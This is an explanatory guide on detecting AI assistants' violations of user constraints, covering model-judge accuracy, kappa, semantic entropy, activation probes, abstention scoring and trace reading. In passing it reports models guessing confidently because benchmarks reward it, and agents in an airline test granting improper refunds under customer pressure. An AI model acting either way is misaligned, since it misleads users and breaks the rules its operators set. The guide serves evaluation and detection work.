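Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but a judge that misses the same violation on every run is consistent and still wrong. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. The paper also compares judges with experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs, which is a more useful test because it can reveal such errors.

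### How accurate current judges are

Pan and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test. They started with 20,685 criteria, had four models judge them a whole checklist at a time, and dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged each remaining criterion separately. The criteria on which they now agreed became the easy set. When the four still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed their reasons, and the criteria on which those two agreed became the hard set.

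GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, barely better than guessing. The judge in *AdvancedIF*, o3-mini, scored 87.2% and 70.2%. On the hard set, o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but it had helped write the answer key. In a sample of 160 criteria, people agreed with the key only 85% of the time, so small differences between the best judges mean little.

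Four judges correctly assessed 71 to 88% of criteria that banned some kind of content, the type closest to "no nuts". GPT-4o correctly assessed only 61% of criteria on the order of items, many of which code can check more reliably.

Peng and colleagues provide a better estimate of what recent judges can do, because people labelled all 2,458 of their criteria. Two groups worked independently, agreed on 90.4% and then settled the rest. These are the balanced accuracies of five of the 18 judges:

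| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, for comparison | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. This is good evidence that a strong model can judge clear criteria. However, the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, which a developer can't do with users' requests. Developers also need to know sensitivity and specificity separately, because a balanced accuracy of 90% could mean a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 82%, or the reverse.

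The judges made two main kinds of mistake. Some treated partial evidence as sufficient. If a user asked for a smooth soup, for example, such a judge might pass a recipe because its lentils are soft. Others added requirements of their own, and might fail a recipe for a smooth soup because it never uses the word "purée".

### DriftBench's check against human raters

A model judge can still miss most of the violations in a particular task. For DriftBench, Kruthof and three volunteers rated research proposals without knowing which model had written them or under which condition. Three people rated each proposal, and a constraint counted as violated if at least two said so.

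The raters found at least one violation in 30 of 109 runs. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6 for most models and GPT-5.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored only five of the 30 runs with violations low enough to indicate one, a sensitivity of 16.7%. It cleared 77 of the other 79, a specificity of 97.5%. If compliance were the positive class, 97.5% would be the sensitivity.

With only 30 violations, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 7% to 34%, and even the upper end is poor. The judge's overall accuracy is misleading because it classified 82 of the 109 runs correctly (75%), only three more than if it had passed every run.

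Checking each constraint separately didn't solve the problem. Another judge did this for 486 constraints from 78 runs, which the raters also labelled. The raters marked 27 constraints as violated. The judge marked none as violated, and labelled six of those 27 as stretched and the other 21 as satisfied. If stretched constraints also count as failures, the judge caught 13 of the 61 failures the raters found.

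Kruthof suggests, as a partial explanation, that the models' own compliance checklists may have persuaded the judges. The raters didn't see these checklists because the rating software had cut them off. A developer could test this explanation by removing the checklists and running the judge again.

The raters' labels are also open to dispute. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another marked 86. The two-out-of-three rule limits the influence of the strictest rater, but some of the 27 violations may still be borderline.

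The two judges also differed from each other. On 1,057 runs that both scored from 0 to 4, GPT-5.4 scored 0.535 points lower than Opus on average. When the judges scored 49 runs a second time, 96% of the scores stayed the same, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.27 points, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.81. Opus may score a model from its own company too high, or GPT-5.4 may score it too low, and the data can't show which.

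Half a point matters because 84.5% of the scores under pressure were 3 or 4, and only a 4 counted as full compliance. A small difference in strictness therefore changed whether many runs counted as fully compliant. The judges still agreed closely on how far scores fell under pressure, differing by at most 0.18 points for any model. One judge can therefore help a developer tell whether a new version is better or worse, provided the judge is about equally strict with both versions. But that judge's estimate of how many outputs break a constraint may be very misleading.

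### Why 96% agreement can mean little

DriftBench also compares a judge with a program. For 104 of its 234 hard constraints, the program could look for a number in the proposal, such as a budget or a sample size. The program and the judge agreed in 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons, but their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.16.

Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that two detectors would reach by chance if they flagged items at the same rates but independently of each other:

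κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the shares of items that each detector flags. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose code and a judge each check 1,000 items:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears |
|---|---|---|
| Code flags | 4 | 18 |
| Code clears | 18 | 960 |

The two raters agree on 964 of 1,000 items, or 96.4%. Each flags 22 items, or 2.2%, so they would agree by chance on 0.022² + 0.978², or about 95.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.964 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957), or about 0.16. Nearly all the agreement comes from the 960 items that neither flags. Of the 40 items that at least one flags, they agree on only four.

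In DriftBench, the judge marked 3.9% of the items as stretched or violated, while the program flagged 0.5%. With rates that far apart, kappa couldn't have exceeded about 0.22 even if the judge had marked every item the program flagged. Part of the gap comes from the "stretched" label, which a program comparing numbers can't easily reproduce. When Kruthof counted only outright violations, the judge and the program agreed on 99.4% of the items, and kappa was 0.37.

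Ranking the checks by agreement would be misleading. Budget limits had the lowest agreement, 89.6%, but the highest kappa, 0.61. Numeric ranges had 97.9% agreement but a kappa of zero.

However, kappa depends on how common violations are, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the detectors are bad. If two detectors each have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is about 0.83 when 20% of the items are violations but about 0.42 when 1% are. Kappas from data with different violation rates are therefore not comparable. Kappa also doesn't show which detector is wrong. A developer who has human labels should report each detector's sensitivity and specificity, and the counts used to calculate them.

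### Catching more violations

A developer whose judge misses too many violations can make its prompt stricter, add more judges or have people review some of the verdicts. The first two can also produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recipes break a constraint, and a judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The table compares it with a stricter prompt, which is assumed to have 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and with groups of judges as good as the original:

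| Method | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 297 |
| One judge with a stricter prompt | 95 | 1,485 |
| Two judges, flag if either does | 96 | 585 |
| Three judges, flag if at least two do | 90 | 26 |

Even the original judge flags mostly compliant recipes, because they are so much more common than violations. The stricter prompt catches 15 more violations but also raises almost 1,200 more false alarms.

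In practice, a sceptical prompt can produce many false alarms. Kruthof gave GPT-5.4 such a prompt and had it judge proposals from five models. It flagged a clear violation in 56.6% of the single-shot proposals, compared with about 5% for the same five models under the ordinary prompt. If the human raters' figure of 7.7% for single-shot runs is roughly right, at least six out of seven of the sceptical judge's reports were false alarms. Its verdicts still carried some information, since it flagged more of the proposals written under pressure (76.0%).

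A stricter prompt can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence that a criterion was met. On coding sessions, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A developer should measure both error rates again after every such change.

A vote among three judges probably helps less than the table suggests. In the table, three judges catch more violations than one and raise far fewer false alarms, but the calculation assumes that they make mistakes independently. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. These overlaps are low, but still higher than chance would produce. If each judge were wrong on 8% of the criteria, independent judges would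 share only about 4% of their combined errors.

Voting is also least reliable when judges disagree, which is when it is most needed. When Pan and colleagues compared four judges with human labels, unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than o3 alone (79.9%). Asking one judge repeatedly is even more limited, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes.

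Disagreement is more useful for deciding which cases a person should read. The developer can accept unanimous verdicts and send the disputed ones to someone qualified, such as a dietitian for a medical diet. *AI Evals* recommends that most teams let one expert set the standard. If several people label the outputs, they should work independently, then discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition that caused them. In the soup example, they might have to decide whether soft bread counts as needing chewing.

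Reviewing only the doubtful cases would have missed most of the violations in DriftBench. Of the 486 constraints that both the judge and the raters labelled, the judge marked 26 as "stretched", meaning doubtful. Reviewing those 26 would have found six of the 27 violations. The judge had passed the other 21. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the passes, which provides some of the data needed to correct the measured violation rate for the judge's mistakes.

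The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If a person has to read each flagged recipe, 1,485 false alarms could take weeks of work. If the software instead requests another recipe from the assistant and checks it, a false alarm adds a few seconds and a small expense. In that case, a strict judge makes sense for the father who can't chew, because he loses very little when it rejects a suitable soup.

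## Detecting confident factual errors

A judge that only compares a recipe with the user's request can pass a dangerous dish if the answer gets a fact wrong. Suppose a user with a fish allergy asks for a steak marinade. The assistant suggests soy sauce, honey, garlic and Worcestershire sauce, and adds that none of them contains fish, but traditional Worcestershire sauce contains anchovies. The answer appears to meet the request, so a detector has to check whether the claim about fish is true.

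An allergen table with an entry for Worcestershire sauce would catch this error. But an assistant can also claim that grilling destroys fish allergens, or that a certain brand of the sauce is made without anchovies, and no ingredient table covers every such claim.

### Checking claims against sources

When reliable sources exist, a developer can check an answer in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false. "It keeps for a year and has no fish in it" becomes two claims, with "Worcestershire sauce" in place of "it".
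2. A search program looks for passages about each claim in a collection of trusted sources.
3. A model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported.

For the marinade, the result might look like this:

| Claim | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Soy sauce is made from soybeans | An encyclopedia article that says so | Supported |
| Worcestershire sauce contains no fish | A list of its usual ingredients, including anchovies | Contradicted |
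| This brand leaves out the anchovies | Nothing about the brand | Unsupported |

An unsupported claim may be true, so the developer has to decide how to handle it. If the claim is that a food is safe for someone with an allergy, it makes sense to treat the claim like a contradicted one and tell the user to read the label.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the share of supported claims in long answers from 11 open-weight models. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 75.2% on one set of questions but 37.1% on topics drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Part of that gap may be because little has been written about some of those topics. Errors became more common as an answer went on. On the first set of questions, a fitted curve put Qwen3-32B's error rate at 11% at the start and about 28% at the end. A developer who can't check every claim therefore shouldn't check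 only the opening ones.

The labelling step often requires comparing a statement with two sources. To check "this marinade contains no fish", a model has to find Worcestershire sauce in the recipe and then confirm in a reference source that the sauce contains anchovies. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, studied the same problem in medicine. A statement such as "pleural effusion is present" had to agree with the patient's X-ray report, and a cited passage from a reference work had to support it.

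One study compared 42 models and a simple word-matching program as claim checkers, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted about 90% of correct, supported statements. It then tested them on statements that the patient's report contradicted. Checkers trained on contradicted statements and one other kind of failure accepted 23.9% of these on average, while checkers trained without contradicted statements accepted 83.0%.

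General-purpose language models with no special training accepted between 22.6% and 38.3% of the statements that the report contradicted, so they evidently read the report. They were told to accept a statement only if the report agreed with it and the cited passage supported it. But they still accepted 83.0% of the statements that agreed with the report but weren't supported by the passage, compared with 16.9% for the specially trained checkers. The general-purpose models had to answer yes or no immediately, and might do better if they could reason first, as GPT-4.1 did when judging constraints.

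The search was a bigger obstacle than the labelling. Of 1,845 statements that agreed with the patient's report, the search found a supporting sentence for only 401 (22%), partly because the reference collection held very few suitable sentences. A checker that correctly requires evidence would therefore reject most of these true statements. Deciding what counts as support is also hard for people. Two radiologists agreed 97.7% of the time on whether a report described a condition, but only 71.9% on whether a reference sentence supported a finding.

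#### The recipe test

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also built a version for recipes. It covered dairy, egg, gluten, peanut, soy and shellfish, and used Wikipedia as the reference. At the same 90% threshold, which rejects a tenth of the true statements, the trained checker accepted 49.3% of the statements that the recipe contradicted, and the word-matching program accepted 89.8%. The word-matching program had no access to the recipe, so it was bound to accept true and false statements equally often.

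The checker missed half of the false statements, but the test was unusually hard. It saw only the cooking directions, and the researchers had removed every case in which the directions named the allergen, so it had to infer eggs from an instruction such as "beat until stiff peaks form". A checker that can read the ingredient list should do much better. The answer key is also imperfect because it came from a keyword search of the ingredients. The search counted "butter" as dairy and "flour" as gluten, so it would mark peanut butter as dairy and rice flour as gluten. The 49.3% also includes false claims that an allergen was present, which are much less dangerous than false claims that one was absent.

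The study also shows how a checker can score well without doing the intended check. Detectors are often scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector correctly ranks one good and one bad example drawn at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the main X-ray test, the word-matching program scored 0.966, higher than any of the untrained language models, although it was never given the patient's report. It could recognise most bad examples from the irrelevant passages they cited.

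A better test keeps the claim and the source the same and changes only the recipe. A developer could give a checker the claim "this marinade contains no fish" once with Worcestershire sauce in the recipe and once without. A checker that ignores the recipe must score both the same. In such pairs, the trained recipe checker gave the higher score to the case where the claim was correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

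### Asking the same question several times

A claim about a small brand or a local restaurant may have no source to search. A detector can then repeat the question and see whether the answer changes, as in the earlier test on oral immunotherapy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

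Comparing the wording of the answers would not work, because a model can express one fact in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2024 with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure. The software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model decides. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the formula is:

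H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose the software collects ten answers from the model to the question "Does Worcestershire sauce contain fish?", and six are no and four are yes. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

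The developer chooses a threshold and flags any claim that scores above it. A flag means only that the model's answers are inconsistent, so someone still has to find out which answer is right. The grouping rule can also cause false alarms. "It contains anchovies" implies "it contains fish", but not the other way round, so the two answers fall into separate groups even though both would warn the user. For a known constraint, the developer can avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question.

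Ten samples can also miss a model's uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples all show its usual answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. More samples would reduce that risk, but each one requires another run of the model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation. It also notes that the method targets only one kind of hallucination, in which the model makes something up.

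### Errors that never vary

If the model says ten times that Worcestershire sauce contains no fish, the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. The model may have learned the error from its training data, for example from the many supposedly vegetarian recipes that include the sauce. As with a judge that repeats its mistake, taking more samples won't reveal the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors work when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. They gave four models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, they called the error *self-consistent*. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is near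 or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

That collapse follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors with almost no entropy. The score could fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary a little. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, detectors that rely on disagreement will miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

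A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as after a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases the model now got wrong. They measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

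Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above that threshold. Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. In one test of the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the wrong answers began with a word that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% began with a word that had a probability of at least 0.9. These percentages don't show how often confident errors happen in ordinary use, because the models had at most 27 billion parameters and the researchers chose settings that produced errors. However, the same questions produced confident errors in two different settings much more often than chance would explain.

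*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found similar shares, from 9% to 43%. It also tested methods for reducing hallucinations and found that some did well on average over all errors but failed disproportionately on the confident ones.

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others that are harder to detect. Once the text says that the sauce contains no fish, the next sentences may say that it is safe for the user and a good substitute for fish sauce. These claims follow from the first error, so the model generates them with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in the run. The later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). A developer who flags a claim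 should therefore also check the ones after it, even if their entropy is low.

When a model keeps repeating an error, asking a different model works better than asking the same one again. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A second model would probably disagree with the first on most of the remaining questions, though the disagreement wouldn't show which model was right.

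### Reading a model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called *activations*. These may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the wording. To look for them, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, record the activations for each, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart.

Tan and colleagues tested probes on the same errors as semantic entropy. They also tried a simpler detector, which asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it gives to "True". The table shows AUROC averaged over four models and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science:

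| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it trained on | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe with a second model, same question set | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probe with a second model, other question set | 0.92 | 0.83 |

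Probes are the best of the single-model detectors here, and they still work when the model repeats its error. But they are less accurate on questions unlike those they were trained on, and most of that loss is on self-consistent errors. Even those unfamiliar questions were short and factual, with a single answer. Claims about ingredients in the middle of a recipe are further from the training data, so a developer should expect a larger drop in accuracy and measure it on labelled recipes before relying on a probe.

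In the last two rows, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe reads the second model's activations. Combining the two probes improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. In a comparison on science questions, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87 on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. Developers usually can't see a commercial model's activations, but they could pass its answers to an open-weight model and probe that model instead. These experiments didn't include any commercial models.

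Probes can also save money by avoiding repeated samples. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* are trained to predict an answer's semantic entropy, not whether it is right, and as *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains, they need only a single run of the model. But even a perfect probe of this kind will predict an entropy of 0 for a self-consistent error, so it keeps the method's main weakness. A developer worried about repeated errors should train the probe on right and wrong answers instead.

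### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most of this detection would be unnecessary if models admitted when they were unsure, for example by saying "I'm not sure whether Worcestershire sauce contains fish, so check the label." Kalai and colleagues argue that models rarely admit uncertainty because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns early training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The ingredients of an obscure sauce may be similar.

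Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a false claim.

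Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B guesses and gets six of them right. Model B has higher accuracy, 76% to 70%, but gives its users 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

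E = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its formula. A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, so it should answer. With the same penalty, model A keeps its 70 points, while model B drops to 76 − 24 × 3, or 4.

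The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some evidence that training matters. It reports on models trained to decline when their confidence is low. One with only four billion parameters learned to match its confidence to its accuracy about as well as the leading models did. Among several leading models, the more accurate ones didn't hallucinate less. Both results suggest that knowing when to abstain is partly a separate skill, which a test of accuracy alone wouldn't encourage.

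A more serious objection is that the threshold helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident that Worcestershire sauce contains no fish will say so at t = 0.75 despite the penalty. Confident errors like those that Simhi and colleagues found would remain. The model would at least lose points for them, so a developer could see them in the score.

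The penalty can also make a useless model look good. At t = 0.75, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while a model that says "I don't know" to every question scores 0. Abstentions therefore need to be counted separately, as refusals do.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme penalizes all errors equally, so a wrong cooking time counts as much as a wrong allergen. It also suits questions with one answer better than a recipe with dozens of claims, where an assistant can be sure of some and unsure of others. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful can still raise its score by guessing if the test counts only right answers.

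Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. This scoring is equivalent to t = 0.5, so a model that is 60% sure a sauce contains no fish still gains 0.2 points on average by saying it contains none. Someone with a fish allergy would want a much higher threshold. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and the model should tell the user to check the label unless it is almost certain.

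## Reading traces to find unexpected violations

Every detector described so far requires someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Suppose a user tells a grocery assistant to buy nothing with nuts. The developer's check finds no nuts in the basket. But when the assistant places the order, it leaves on a setting that lets the shop replace anything out of stock with a similar product. The shop runs out of oat biscuits and sends almond ones. Nobody thought to write a check for that setting, but a person reading the trace could notice that the assistant left it on.

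*AI Evals* advises developers to write most checks only after seeing how their product fails, because a language model can go wrong in too many ways to predict. It makes an exception for rules where success is easy to define, such as never mentioning a competitor. A ban on nuts is that kind of rule, so a developer should write the check before launch and read traces to find failures the check doesn't cover.

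### Error analysis

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a systematic way to do this reading, which they adapted from qualitative research. It has five steps:

1. The developer gathers about 100 traces that cover different users and kinds of request.
2. Someone who knows the subject, such as a dietitian, reads at least 30 of them and writes a free-form note on the first thing that goes wrong in each.
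3. The reader groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each.
4. A language model searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.
5. The reading continues until new traces stop revealing categories or changing existing ones.

In the grocery example, one note might read "let the shop choose substitutes on a nut-free order" and another "left the choice of birthday cake to the bakery". Together they suggest a category nobody had planned for, in which the assistant hands a decision to someone who doesn't know about the allergy.

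A person reads the first 30 traces without the model's help, because its guesses could influence what they notice. *AI Evals* also tells readers to record problems that aren't the model's fault, and to wait until later to look for causes.

Noting only the first failure saves time, since one early mistake often causes several later ones, but it can also hide a violation. If an assistant misreads the delivery date in its first message and places an unapproved order in its last, the reader will note only the misread date. Husain and Shankar allow readers to note every independent failure, which is safer for hard constraints.

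Reading until nothing new turns up works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. If a failure affects a share p of traces, the chance that n random traces include no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 traces, that chance is about 0.6% for a failure that affects 5% of traces, and 37% for one that affects 1%.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough chance that the next randomly chosen trace will show a new category. It is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories that have appeared exactly once and n is the number of traces read so far. If four categories have appeared once each in 100 traces, about one in the next 25 traces should show something new, so it is too early to stop reading. The estimate doesn't work for traces that a model picked out because they resembled earlier failures.

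#### Evidence that it works

Husain and Shankar sell a course on evaluation, and their guide includes a discount code for it. They say they have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on their own projects. Neither figure is evidence that their method finds more violations than another would. They call their advice "sharp opinions", and their recommendation to read 100 traces is a rule of thumb.

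Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for reading traces in general in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent must follow company policy while serving simulated airline customers. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Model judges then read each log alongside the official answer, without seeing the grade, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

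They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that increase was inevitable, because the search started with tasks that hardly any agent solved. The evidence for the faults is stronger, since Cuadron and colleagues had already reported many of them in 2025.

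Reading the logs also revealed violations that the benchmark scores didn't show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for something the airline's policy didn't allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now, and the rules came from the airline, not the user, but a score might also not show that a model broke a user's constraints.

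Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare Husain and Shankar's five steps with any other procedure, so their results support reading traces, but not any particular number of traces or way of grouping notes.

### Choosing which traces to read

A popular assistant produces far more traces than anyone can read, and each way of choosing among them misses something:

| Method | How it chooses | What it tends to miss |
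|---|---|---|
| Random | Every trace has the same chance | Rare violations, if the batch is small |
| Clustered | Software groups similar traces and takes some from each group | Violations that look like ordinary traces |
| Classifier-led | A model or verifier flags likely failures | Failures unlike those it already detects |
| Complaint-led | The developer reads traces that users complained about | Violations that users don't notice or report |

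Clustering helps a reader find unusual requests, such as the few written in Welsh. But a macaron recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to looks almost the same as one for a user without an allergy, so the software will probably group both with other desserts. Grouping traces by the constraints users stated would help more than grouping them by topic.

A classifier trained on recipes with hidden nuts will find more such recipes, which helps improve the nut check. It is unlikely to flag the substitution setting in the grocery example, because the words in that trace have nothing to do with nuts.

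Complaints are easy to collect and often point to serious problems, but a user who doesn't know that Worcestershire sauce contains anchovies won't report the violation. If 100 of 10,000 traces contain a violation and one affected user in 20 complains, the developer will hear about five of the 100, probably the most obvious ones.

*AI Evals* recommends starting with the methods that explore most widely and moving to targeted ones as the developer learns what to look for, while keeping some random traces in every batch. For a rare and serious violation, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues suggest focusing mostly on avoiding misses, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. Violations will be more common in a targeted batch than in ordinary use, so the developer has to weight the results before estimating how often they occur in ordinary use.

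Reviewers also have to repeat the reading, since a new model or prompt can fail in new ways. The guide suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces per review, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between reviews.

### Test requests built from combinations

Before launch, a developer has no user traces to read. They could ask a language model for test requests, but it tends to produce many similar ones. *AI Evals* recommends choosing a few features that vary between requests and combining their values. For a recipe app, the features might be diet (vegan, gluten-free or none), cuisine (Italian, Asian or comfort food) and complexity (simple, multi-step or unusual). These three features, with three values each, give 27 combinations.

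The developer writes the first 20 combinations by hand. A language model adds more, and a separate prompt turns each one into a request. The developer then runs the requests through the whole system and reads the traces. Generating every combination ensures that rare ones are included, although the developer has to filter out those that make no sense. Letting a model choose them gives more realistic requests but fewer unusual ones.

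The rewriting can weaken a constraint, as it does in the guide's example. The combination of vegan, Italian and multi-step becomes "I need a dairy-free lasagna recipe that I can prep the day before." A dairy-free lasagna can still contain beef or egg pasta, so the request no longer requires a vegan recipe.

If the developer keeps "vegan" as the label, the test results will be wrong. Suppose 100 requests have that label, but 20 of them ask only for dairy-free food. The assistant does everything users ask, and puts meat or eggs in ten of those 20 dishes. A verifier that follows the label would wrongly report ten violations. If the developer used the same labels to test a model judge, a judge that correctly passed those ten dishes would appear to have missed ten violations.

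Changing the 20 labels to "dairy-free" would fix those errors but would leave only 80 tests of vegan requests. A developer who didn't notice the problem might believe the assistant had handled 20 vegan requests that it never received.

A rewrite that strengthens a constraint is more dangerous. If "vegetarian" becomes "plant-based", a verifier that follows the original "vegetarian" label will pass a cheese lasagna, which most people who ask for plant-based food would reject. To catch both errors, a person or a second model can read each finished request without seeing its label and write down the constraint. The developer then corrects or discards any request where that constraint differs from the label. Varied wording is still useful because real users write things like "we don't eat anything that comes from an animal".

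These requests can't show how often a violation occurs in real use, because the developer decided how many of each kind to include. The guide also warns that generated examples often lack the subtleties of high-stakes fields such as medicine. The requests vary only in ways that someone thought of, though the assistant's responses may still be surprising.

### Criteria drift

Readers also change their standards as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building checks. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used their marks to choose between possible checks.

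The researchers call the change in standards *criteria drift*, and found two forms of it. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began with a rule that every item the model picked out had to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that broke the rule to varying degrees, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns.

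The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags, which turned out to be ambiguous. One practitioner thought this ruled out extracting "Nike" from a tweet that contained "#Nike", while another wanted the model to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second practitioner's intention.

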